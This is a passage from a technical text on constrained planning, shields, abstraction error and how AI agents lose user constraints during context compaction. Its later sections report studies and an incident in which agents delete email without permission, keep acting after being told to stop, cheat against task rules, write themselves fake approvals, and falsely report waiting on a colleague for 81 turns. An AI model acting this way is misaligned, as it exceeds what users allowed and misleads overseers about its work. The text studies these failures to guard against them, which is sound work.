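Suppose the software can first ask Ben for consent, which takes one step and earns nothing, and he agrees with probability 0.8. Starting without consent, the discounted probabilities after asking are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "consented" and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "not consented". If the software then opens the file regardless, the chain is worth

0.72 × 7.29 + 0.18 × 4.59 = 6.075.

The chain's table also gives the discounted probabilities of two endings: a finished report with consent (0.72 × 0.6561 ≈ 0.47) and a finished report with a breach (0.18 × 0.6561 ≈ 0.12).

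The software can do better by leaving the file closed if Ben refuses:

0.72 × 7.29 + 0.18 × 5.83 ≈ 6.30.

If nothing of value follows the report, this plan is also better than leaving the file closed without asking, which is worth 5.83. A planner without the machine state would never find it, because in that planner's model asking Ben earns no reward and changes nothing, so it only delays the report.

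### Restricting the options

A penalty for opening the file, like the penalty for a broken promise, counts against the act but doesn't rule it out. Someone who thinks the bank must never open the file without consent can instead restrict the option to start only in pairs where Ben has agreed. This works if consent can't change while the option runs.

A *shield* is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe choices. The usual kind blocks every action with a nonzero probability of leading to a forbidden state. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain that such a shield is safe and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. They prove that no shield can guarantee both once some risk is acceptable.

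To adapt their counterexample to the loan, suppose a coin toss decides whether Ben's wages arrive in cash or by cheque. If he gambles them, he will certainly break his promise, and Ann accepts at most a ½ probability of that. A plan to gamble only cash meets this limit, and so does a plan to gamble only a cheque. But a shield observes only the payment that arrives, so if it allows both plans, it must also allow him to gamble whichever payment he receives, which makes a breach certain.

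In another of their examples, a shield can safely allow an action only if the agent took the less risky of two actions earlier. Such shields need a memory, as the consent rule does. Heck and colleagues build shields that start out strict and permit more actions as they process more histories, while always keeping the risk below the limit. This strong guarantee assumes a correct model of the environment, and a permissive shield may need a very large set of histories.

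*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a model of the environment. It learns the probability that an entire option will run safely, which is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. If each of four steps is safe with probability 0.97, the option is safe with probability 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. The method then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety and rescales the results to sum to 1. This discourages unsafe options without forbidding them. If an agent would choose equally between options with safety 0.9 and 0.3, it now chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the chance of a violation falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

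Ascari and colleagues prove that the safety probability is well defined and that repeated calculation converges to it if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. They don't prove a limit on violations. In their simulated city, pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours, and the agent observes whether it is school time. As with consent, a fact settled beforehand determines whether the same option is safe. On a map where the agent involuntarily repeated its last move 30% of the time, their method had 98% fewer violations than a shield that checks only the next step. The reduction was 75% when the method learned the safety probabilities during training. These improvements are large, but they came from tests in which the researchers supplied the options, the safety rules were correct and the sensors made no errors.

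Sometimes a restriction makes the task impossible. *The Logical Options Framework* (2021) separates what an agent must eventually achieve from what it must never do, and tracks the prohibitions with a separate automaton. If the task depends on events that the agent doesn't control, the framework can't guarantee that the agent will finish it, and a user may have to decide whether the task or the prohibition comes first. If the bank insists on a full report and Ben refuses to share his file, no choice of options will satisfy both.

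### Interrupting an option

Ben might also withdraw his consent after the option has started. Sutton and colleagues prove a general result about such changes. If an agent switches whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing, it does at least as well as it would by finishing every option. In one of their navigation tasks, the best plan that ran every option to its end took 600 steps. The same plan with interruptions took 474, close to the 425 steps of the best possible route.

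Suppose Ben withdraws his consent after the first step. If the software continues, it opens the file on the next step and finishes the report two steps later, which is worth

−3 + 0.9² × 10 = 5.10.

Starting again with the file closed is worth 5.83, so the software should switch. If Ben hadn't withdrawn his consent, continuing would be worth 8.10. The software makes the right choice in both cases, provided the machine state changes when he withdraws his consent and the software checks that state before every step.

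The theorem covers only the rewards in the model, and some procedures are fair only if people complete them. For example, the mother who tosses a coin to decide who gets a treat would keep interrupting the procedure to toss again if no machine state recorded the first toss.

### Constraining the inner policy

Another approach is to change how the agent carries out the option. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) uses a high-level policy that picks a new subgoal every few steps and a low-level policy that tries to reach it. At first, the researchers required only that the subgoals be safe. The high-level policy could then pick safe places that were hard to reach, such as a spot behind an obstacle. Even with a good subgoal, a robot might accelerate dangerously on the way. A safe end state therefore didn't guarantee safe behavior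 along the way, just as a finished report doesn't show whether anyone opened the file.

They therefore also train the low-level policy in a learned model of the world. They simulate a run towards the subgoal and penalize the policy if a randomly chosen step looks unsafe. Penalizing every step made training less stable and the agent less safe, which they attribute partly to the model's growing errors. In tests on long navigation and manipulation tasks, the method stayed within its cost limit across repeated runs, but this doesn't prove that the limit will hold elsewhere. The costs also depend only on the current state, so a rule about earlier consent would again require a machine state.

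Gorbov and colleagues limit the expected total cost, but an average can hide rare, serious breaches. An option with a cost of 10 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest has an average cost of 1, the same as an option with a cost of 1 in every run. The planner in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) can instead limit the average cost of the worst cases. For the worst tenth of runs, that average is 10 for the first option and 1 for the second. The planner can also adjust to a new limit without retraining.

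When the total cost is limited, one can no longer plan each macro-action separately. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) handles this by searching for a way to divide the budget among the subproblems. If Ann tolerates two late payments a year, whether Ben may pay late in June depends on how often he has already paid late that year. The machine could track this from month to month with one state for each number of late payments.

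### Options built from a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues derive the options from the machine, whereas the approach so far started with the options and updated the machine state to match. Their method creates one option for each transition in the machine. For a robot that has to bring both coffee and mail to an office, this gives nine options, including four for staying in the same machine state. A higher-level policy chooses among the options, deciding, for example, whether to fetch the coffee or the mail first. An option stops as soon as the machine state changes, so the agent can reconsider immediately when Ben withdraws his consent.

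However, the method can settle on a worse plan because each option tries to reach its next machine state as quickly as possible, without considering what happens afterwards. In one task, the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even though a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. Similarly, an option that moves Ben from "owed" to "kept" might pay Ann on day 20 and leave him unable to pay his rent, when he could have waited for his wages on day 25. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method based on counterfactual experiences avoids this problem. It learns about single actions and converges to an optimal policy when it stores a separate value for each pair and action.

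*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proves how quickly an agent can learn to choose among options of this kind. The expected squared error in the agent's estimates of the options' values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of learning. The learned policy is optimal only among policies that choose among the given options, so it doesn't correct an option that pays Ann too early.

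Their result also fits some promises better than others. It concerns the average reward per step over an endless run, which a single penalty of 10 doesn't change. It also assumes that, whatever the agent does, the process can't end up permanently in one of two separate sets of states. The loan machine violates this assumption because "kept" and "broken" are both permanent. A machine that returned to "none" after each loan could satisfy it, and if Ben borrowed regularly, the average would then reflect how often he broke his word.

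## How approximation errors grow over long horizons

A planner that chains monthly models to cover a year gets the right answer if every monthly model is exact. If each model is slightly wrong, each month after the first starts with errors from the month before. Some of these errors fade, while others stay in the record permanently.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) drops the requirement that a coarse model be exact. In its running example, El Niño, the detailed model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific, and the coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. Earlier researchers had learned such a coarse model from data. One of its temperature states matched what is usually called El Niño, but the model's predictions only came close to the actual outcomes.

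An *approximate causal abstraction* is a coarse causal model that satisfies the consistency condition up to some error. In the notation for exact abstraction, a simple version requires

d(τ(D(i)), C(ω(i))) ≤ e for every allowed intervention i,

where d is a distance and e is the largest error the modeller accepts. An exact abstraction has e = 0.

Beckers and colleagues let the modeller choose how far apart two outcomes are. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) object in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* that the modeller must then decide how important the coarse variables are before knowing whether they are any good. This objection seems weaker for process values, because Ann cares about the promise before anyone builds a model. It therefore makes sense to put "kept" and "broken" far apart even when the balances are the same.

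Errors can combine when a modeller simplifies the same model more than once, for example from days to months and then from months to years, or runs one simplified model for many steps.

### Simplifying a model more than once

Rischel and Weichwald model a room with two air conditioners and a thermometer, then simplify the model in two steps. The first step removes one air conditioner's effect on the temperature, and the second removes the other's. They measure each error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of two models' probabilities. With both air conditioners on their top setting, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the error from the first model to the last is 1.52. The first model gives a 39% chance of a reading above the lowest value, and the last gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%.) They prove that the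 total error can be arbitrarily large, however small the two separate errors are.

For example, suppose a daily model gives a 10% chance that Ben breaks his promise, a monthly model gives 1%, and a yearly model gives one in a million. The KL error is 0.14 from the daily model to the monthly one and 0.08 from the monthly model to the yearly one, but 1.06 from the daily model directly to the yearly one. The second step's error is small because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the monthly model, which gives a breach only a 1% chance.

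Rischel and Weichwald use the *Jensen–Shannon distance* instead. If a fair coin decides which of two models an outcome is drawn from, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin toss, so it lies between 0 and 1. The two air conditioner steps now have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total error never exceeds the sum of the separate errors, which is 0.42 here. The proof relies on the facts that the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances to a third, and that processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart.

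Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, prove the same inequality for four measures of error. The total can be smaller than the first error, because a second change to the model may undo the first. They also warn that a low error can mean very little. For example, a coarse model with only one state has zero consistency error because it makes no predictions that could be wrong.

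One of their other measures, information loss, can detect this. It translates the coarse prediction back into detailed outcomes and compares the result with the detailed model's prediction. The translation spreads probability evenly over all outcomes with the same summary. If "kept" and "broken" share the summary "closed", it gives each a probability of ½, which is wrong if Ben always pays.

The latest result of this kind, from Méloux and colleagues, uses an error measure that averages over interventions instead of taking the worst case. They use the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to any event. For Ben's promise, the two steps have errors of 0.09 and almost 0.01, and the total is almost 0.10. If the penalty for a breach is 10, the yearly model understates the expected penalty by about 1.

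The proof that the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step assumes that the tests at different levels match. Suppose the yearly action "Ben pays" covers cash and bank transfers in the monthly model, and the daily model has one way to pay in cash and three ways to make a transfer. Choosing evenly between cash and transfer means testing cash half the time, but choosing evenly among the four daily versions means testing it a quarter of the time. If the model is wrong mainly about cash, the two average errors give that mistake different weights, and the total error may exceed their sum.

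These guarantees cover changes of level, but a modeller can't use them to check a causal chain one link at a time. Zennaro and colleagues prove that a coarse model can be exactly right about the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z, but wrong about the effect of X on Z.

In the loan example, Ben borrows in January with probability ½ and pays Ann in March if and only if he borrowed, whatever his February balance. A coarse model contains only the chain from January's borrowing to February's balance to March's payment. It can correctly predict how borrowing affects the balance, and it correctly gives a ½ chance of payment when someone sets the balance. But if someone makes Ben borrow, the model still gives a ½ chance that he pays, when he certainly will. Each monthly model is correct, but combining them gives a wrong model of the quarter because the February balance doesn't include the obligation.

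### Running one model for many steps

Let g(t) be the gap after t steps between the coarse model's state and the summary of the true state. Two numbers limit how fast it can grow. The *one-step error* ε is the most that the coarse model can go wrong in one step from a correct starting point. The *sensitivity* L is the most by which one step can multiply a gap that already exists. So

g(t + 1) ≤ L × g(t) + ε.

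If the model starts with no gap, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps it is

ε(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εH if L = 1.

As an example, take a bookkeeper whose monthly update of Ben's debt can be off by 1. With amounts in hundreds, ε = 0.01.

| What happens to old debt each month | L | Limit after 10 months | After 50 months | After 100 months |
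|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben repays half of it | 0.5 | just under 0.02 | just under 0.02 | just under 0.02 |
| It stays the same | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| It grows by 10% interest | 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When Ben repays half his debt each month, half of any old error disappears too, so the books are never wrong by more than 2. If the debt instead grows with interest, the books could be wrong by about 1,160 after 50 months, because the earliest errors grow with interest too.

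In these worst cases, every error goes in the same direction. If the debt stays the same and the monthly errors are independent, average zero, and have a typical size of 0.01, the typical gap after 50 months is only 0.01 × √50 ≈ 0.07.

Sensitivity also matters when a modeller changes the level of description. Rischel and Weichwald point out that if error is measured as a distance between outcomes, the total error is guaranteed not to exceed the sum of the separate errors only if the maps between models don't stretch distances (L ≤ 1). The modeller can look for a map with this property, but can't choose the interest rate on Ben's debt.

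A longer time step can help when L is above 1. The monthly model with interest can accumulate an error of 0.16 in ten months, so a model that predicts ten months at once has a better guarantee if its error is smaller than that. With an error of 0.05 per ten-month step, the limit after 50 months is about 3.7 instead of 11.6. However, the ten-month model has to keep track of any deadlines within each step.

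### Rules that allow no breach

Small errors in a recorded debt can shrink over time, but an error about whether Ben ever broke a rule persists. Suppose he repays half his debt each month and has promised never to owe more than 300 above his average. One month he owes 301 above it, but the books show 299. The error of 2 shrinks in the following months, but the promise stays marked as kept because the error put the recorded debt on the wrong side of the limit.

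The risk grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent probability p of a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label in H steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᴴ.

For p = 0.01, this is 63% over 100 steps and 99.3% over 500. To keep it below 5% over 500 steps, p would have to be about 0.0001.

Some wrong labels leave the final verdict correct. If Ben never broke the rule, a single false alarm marks it as broken. If he broke it once, the verdict is wrong only if the label for that step is wrong and no other step has a false alarm. With an error rate of 1% in both directions, the chance of that over 100 steps is about 0.4%.

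The record's errors are therefore mostly false reports that someone broke the rule. If 5% of borrowers break the rule once in 100 steps and the rest never do, the record marks about 65% of all borrowers as having broken it. Only about 8% of those marked really did, so a bank that relied on the record would mostly punish people who had kept their promises.

Repeated rewriting can also erase the note of a breach from the record. If each rewriting has a 1% chance of losing the note, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewritings. This is a concern with AI agents that repeatedly condense their own logs.

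Values that depend on how often something happens are much less sensitive to labelling errors than values that depend on whether it ever happens. If Ann cares about the share of payments that Ben makes late, labels that are wrong 1% of the time change the expected share by at most one percentage point, whether there are 100 payments or 500. A modeller should therefore check which kind of value is involved before deciding how accurate the labels need to be.

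### When mistakes come in clusters

The 63% and 99.3% figures are based on the assumption that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. Tests of long-running AI agents provide some evidence about this. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models, in which the kinds of failure changed with task length, and planning errors and forgotten constraints became dominant in longer tasks. The paper describes the usual view that even a small error rate per step compounds until the agent almost always fails, but a single error rate for every step doesn't capture this change. Forgotten constraints are a particular worry for process values because a constraint is often a rule about how to do the task.

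*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that ten models had average success rates of 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. If a long task were like four short ones in a row with independent failures, an average model would succeed on 0.763⁴ ≈ 34% of long tasks. The observed 50.5% is well above that, although differences in quality between the models explain part of the gap.

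One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, below the 33.0% expected if errors were independent. This shortfall suggests that the parts of a long task are harder than a short task. The paper instead attributes such results to errors that persist once an agent has made them. That explanation is doubtful because persistent errors cluster in the same runs, which by itself should raise success on long tasks. For example, if about a quarter of runs went wrong at the start and the rest stayed sound, the success rate would be about 76% at any length.

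The paper's figures on early failures are more informative. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Many of these runs failed before mistakes could build up over several subtasks.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in detail. Half of the faults that led to failure occurred within the first 18% of the run. This isn't strong evidence against a constant error rate, because the study recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure. With a 10% chance of a fault at each of 33 steps, about half of all first faults would also occur within the first seven steps.

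The events after the fault are better evidence. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

One of their examples, from another published set of runs, shows how a single fault can produce many false reports. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

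These results fit a division between sound and derailed runs better than a smooth decline, but they don't establish that division. Average success rates can't show how individual runs went. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only at failures and used a language model to annotate them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

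Whether mistakes cluster makes a large difference to rules that allow no breach. The table compares independent mistakes with an extreme case where 98% of histories have no wrong labels and the other 2% have wrong labels at random on half their steps.

| | Independent mistakes | Clustered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of wrong labels | 1% | 1% |
| Histories of 100 steps with a wrong label | 63% | 2% |
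| Histories of 500 steps with a wrong label | 99.3% | 2% |
| Chance that five random checks find a wrong label in an affected history of 100 steps | 8% | 97% |

A 1% label error rate therefore doesn't determine how many histories have a wrong verdict. If mistakes cluster, they affect fewer histories and a few spot checks find most of them. But the checks have to be independent of the original labels, because a reviewer who also believed that Alex had received the question would have approved all 81 reports.

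### Checks, segments and error budgets

The most direct remedy is to check the summary against the raw record at regular intervals. If the bookkeeper corrects Ben's debt every ten months, the gap never exceeds 0.16, even with 10% interest. To check a rule, the reviewer has to read the events since the last check, not just the balances. If reviewers correct 95% of independent wrong labels, the chance that at least one remains after 500 steps falls from 99.3% to 22%. Checking more often, with equal thoroughness, doesn't change that figure, but it shortens the time people spend acting on a wrong label. Someone also has to keep the raw record until the check is complete.

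Wang, Wen and colleagues examined which kinds of control could have addressed the faults in their failed runs. Requirements fixed at the start, checks of the agent's beliefs against its environment, and independent judges who read the unused evidence would have addressed most of them. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

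Restoring an earlier state is especially risky for process values. It doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, and Wang, Wen and colleagues note that a restored agent may repeat a payment. It can also erase the agent's record of a breach. If the bank's software opens Ben's private file without consent and the bank then restores the software to its state an hour earlier, the software has no record of opening the file. The log of breaches should therefore be stored where a restoration doesn't change it.

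Another option is to divide the history into shorter segments and give each its own verdict, which shows the reviewer where to look. The verdict on the whole history is no more reliable, because one false alarm in any segment still marks the rule as broken. Suppose Ben kept the rule for 500 steps and each label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. With segments of ten steps, about five of the 50 will contain a false alarm, so the reviewer can clear Ben by rereading about 50 steps instead of 500. Rereading only the marked segments doesn't find unmarked breaches, so this method suits records in which breaches rarely go unmarked. Each segment must also pass on any open obligations to the next.

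For debts and other quantities, dividing a long horizon into shorter segments helps only if each segment starts from a corrected value. Otherwise the error carries over from one segment to the next, as it would without the division.

An *error budget* divides the total risk of error that people are willing to accept among rules and steps. This works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. A bank that accepts a 5% risk of any wrong verdict could allow 1% for the rule about private files and 4% for all its other rules together. Spread evenly over 500 steps, the 1% allows an error rate of 0.00002 per step. If the software can open a file at only five of those steps, and the bank can reliably identify them, each can have an error rate of 0.002, or a person could read all five.

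The bank can also allow for error when it applies a numerical limit. If its figure for Ben's debt may be off by 2, it should look up the exact amount only when the figure is within 2 of the limit, because only then could the error change the decision.

Small error budgets are hard to verify because rare errors take many tests to find. Méloux and colleagues found that if a wrong explanation differs from the right one in a fraction p of cases, the number of tests needed to detect it grows in proportion to 1/p. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.002, the bank needs about 1,500 independent tests without a mistake, or about 150,000 for a rate below 0.00002.

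## Summaries that AI agents keep of their own past

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw had deleted email from her inbox without permission. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she explained, was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent that runs out of room replaces its earlier working record with a shorter one. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she said (quoted in Willison, 2026).

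This explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. According to the database, the agent tried to delete emails, but Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox. A lost instruction can't fully explain what happened, because the agent kept running commands after Yue had repeatedly told it to stop. Researchers have since tested her explanation in controlled experiments.

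### How compaction works

An agent of this kind consists of a language model and a program around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold shows the model the user's instructions and everything that has happened so far. The model picks an action, such as opening an email, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the history. The model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and this limit is its *context window*. Compaction keeps the history within the limit:

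1. After each response, the scaffold counts the tokens in the history.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, the scaffold asks a model, usually the same one, to summarize the work so far.
3. The scaffold starts a new context with the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.
4. The agent works until the history reaches the threshold again. The next summary then covers the previous summary and whatever came after it.

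Agents typically summarize their history when it fills 90 to 95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that agents build each new summary on the previous one because rereading the full history every time would take a lot of computation. A detail that one summary leaves out is therefore missing from later ones too, unless the agent comes across it again.

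In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries of histories of about 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times shorter than the histories they replaced. The length of a summary hardly depends on the length of the history. With one model and prompt, the summary was 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for a history of 100,000, so each event in the longer history got far less space.

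Compaction is a summary map, and *KVMem* (2026) notes that two different histories can have the same compact version. A history in which Yue asked the agent to wait and one in which she didn't could both be summarized as "Goal: clean up the inbox. Next step: continue with the older newsletters." This summary doesn't determine whether deleting the next newsletter is acceptable, so it is not an evaluative statistic.

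### Instructions about how to do a task

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a *side constraint*, meaning a requirement or preference from the user that governs how a system carries out a task and still applies to later responses or actions. Removing it leaves the main goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. In "Email Sarah that I'll be late, but from now on show me drafts before sending anything", the goal is to inform Sarah, and the side constraint is to show drafts first, which still applies to the next email.

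One experiment imitated Yue's case with an inbox of 460 emails and an agent asked to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The scaffold compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, before the agent had read everything. Twenty runs were taken to this point, and each was continued with five different messages, such as "Continue", none of which authorized a deletion.

| | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
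|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison because those sessions started from the same summaries and the same mailboxes. Before compaction, the agent was at an earlier stage of the task and may have had less reason to delete anything. Only 25 sessions had summaries that kept the instruction, and the agent deleted email in 2 of these (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions used only 20 distinct summaries.

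The 13 failures after a reminder show that restoring the words isn't always enough. In one, the agent wrote itself something that resembled an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting. A summary can also change the goal. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and a reminder to wait doesn't fully correct that change.

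Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, near the start of long histories of chats, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them, but the rate varied widely. With a prompt that reserves a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in the research histories but only 7% in the chats. The chats were an unusually hard test because each history combined about 128 separate conversations. An early constraint may therefore have looked out of date, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". But no method kept more than 29% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks, either.

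Even with the constraint somewhere in the full, uncompacted history, the model gave the compliant answer to a multiple-choice question only 59 to 71% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% without any constraint. When the researchers put the constraint after the summary, the figure was at least 93%. Leaving a rule buried in a long history can therefore be almost as bad as losing it in a poor summary.

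### Good scores despite missing rules

Someone who judged compaction by whether agents finish their tasks could miss all this. Salle and colleagues tested coding agents on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch, and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did worse when the scaffold compacted its history more often. Its score on reproducing research papers was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

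The program-building tasks had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After the first compaction, an average of 0.92 of the three rules was missing, although the summary prompt contained an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

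Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another pass checked whether the next summary preserved them. About 81% survived, but the losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Share missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
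| What not to do or change | 36.8% |

Instructions about conduct were about six times as likely to disappear as specifications of the product. A second judge from another model family found 24.5% of all constraints missing, compared with the first judge's 19%, but product specifications were still lost least often.

The 81% here and the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests are compatible because they come from different conditions, and neither is a general survival rate for instructions. Constraints in the real sessions concerned the work in progress, and more than a third of them described features of the product. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints far back in histories that were often about something else.

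Salle and colleagues attribute the unevenness to whether information also exists outside the conversation. Suppose Ann has an agent that manages her loans. A file lists Ben's debt of 100 and the deadline, and Ann has told the agent in conversation never to contact Ben without asking her. If a summary omits the amount, the agent can reread the file. But if it omits Ann's instruction, nothing in the file shows that it is missing, and the agent may send Ben a reminder without asking her. The agent would still recover the money, so a score based on repayment wouldn't change.

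A rule can also persist outside a file, through the model's training or in the system message. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, compared rules specific to one organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, with general safety norms, such as not reading out a secret key. Compaction raised violations of the organizational rules by 50 percentage points and violations of the general norms by only 6. Models' training already discourages many violations of general norms, so agents often respect them even without a reminder. In a separate test of organizational rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold keeps unchanged.

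### Whether a missing rule changes behaviour

The clearest test of what omission does comes from Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent has to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of a failing service, but must not carry it out without the owner's approval. A check then fails, and a tool that would restore the old version immediately becomes available. Across four such tasks, the researchers compared three versions of the context, with 100 runs of each:

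| What the agent sees | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that keeps the constraints | 0% |
| Summary that omits them | 87% |

Shortening the history did no harm as long as the constraints remained. The 87% figure is not an estimate of how often real agents misbehave after compaction, because the researchers deliberately removed the constraints, put the agents under pressure, and used four tasks that had already produced many violations. Across all ten tasks in the same series, the rate was 62%.

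Chen let models write the summaries themselves. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke a rule while it was still in view, but after one compaction, 30% of runs broke it. Without any rule, the figure was 47%. The quality of the summary mattered more than the agent that read it. A GLM agent broke rules in 7% of runs when GLM had written the summary, but in 53% when DeepSeek had. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, GLM violated it 60% of the time. Restoring the rule reduced violations to zero.

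The evidence from long coding tasks is much weaker. Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules did not start it. Their figures support this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, but not for GPT-5.4 (1 of 11) or GPT-5.3-Codex (0 of 10). Most of these two models' first violations came after a summary that had omitted the rule they broke. That is little evidence that the omissions caused the violations, because the two models' summaries omitted most rules at almost every compaction.

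A more direct comparison excludes runs that cheated before the first compaction. Agents later broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary omitted it and in 0.3% of cases where the summary kept it. In the real coding sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of those omitted and 19% of those kept. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Cheating could also cause the omission, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate the rule against it.

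The studies fit together if a missing rule matters mainly when the agent has an opportunity to break it. Ying and colleagues found no violations at all in runs without such an opportunity, even when the constraints were missing. As an illustration, suppose summaries lose a rule half the time, an opportunity arises in one session in 50, and an agent without the rule takes it 87% of the time. If these are independent, the share of sessions with a breach of this kind is

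0.5 × 0.02 × 0.87 ≈ 0.9%.

This is a small share, but a user with one important inbox might still not accept it.

### Repeated compaction

Long sessions involve many compactions. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 sets of instructions for real coding agents and repeatedly had Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut them to half their length. They prompted it to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five, only 10% remained.

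If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only 0.53⁵ ≈ 4% would have survived. Instead, 10% survived, which means that later rounds kept about 66% each. Rules that survived once were therefore more likely to survive again. The test may exaggerate the losses, because the researchers cut off any text beyond the length limit before counting. Many such instructions also come from files that a scaffold could reload.

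Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in their coding runs. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. Part of this rise may be due to a change in which models were still being compacted, since the GPT models needed more compactions than Claude Opus 4.6 and also lost more rules each time.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in the agent's work grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary also influences the next. Rules don't seem to disappear at an accelerating rate, perhaps because a summary can lose each rule only once. But summaries can also gain false entries, and the number of those has no such limit. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific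 entry in the summary.

A false entry in a summary can be as dangerous as a missing rule. If a summary of Yue's session had included "User approved the deletions", also keeping her original instruction would not have protected her email.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to ask for constraints more explicitly. Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. In the chat histories, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The change takes almost no effort, but most constraints are still lost.

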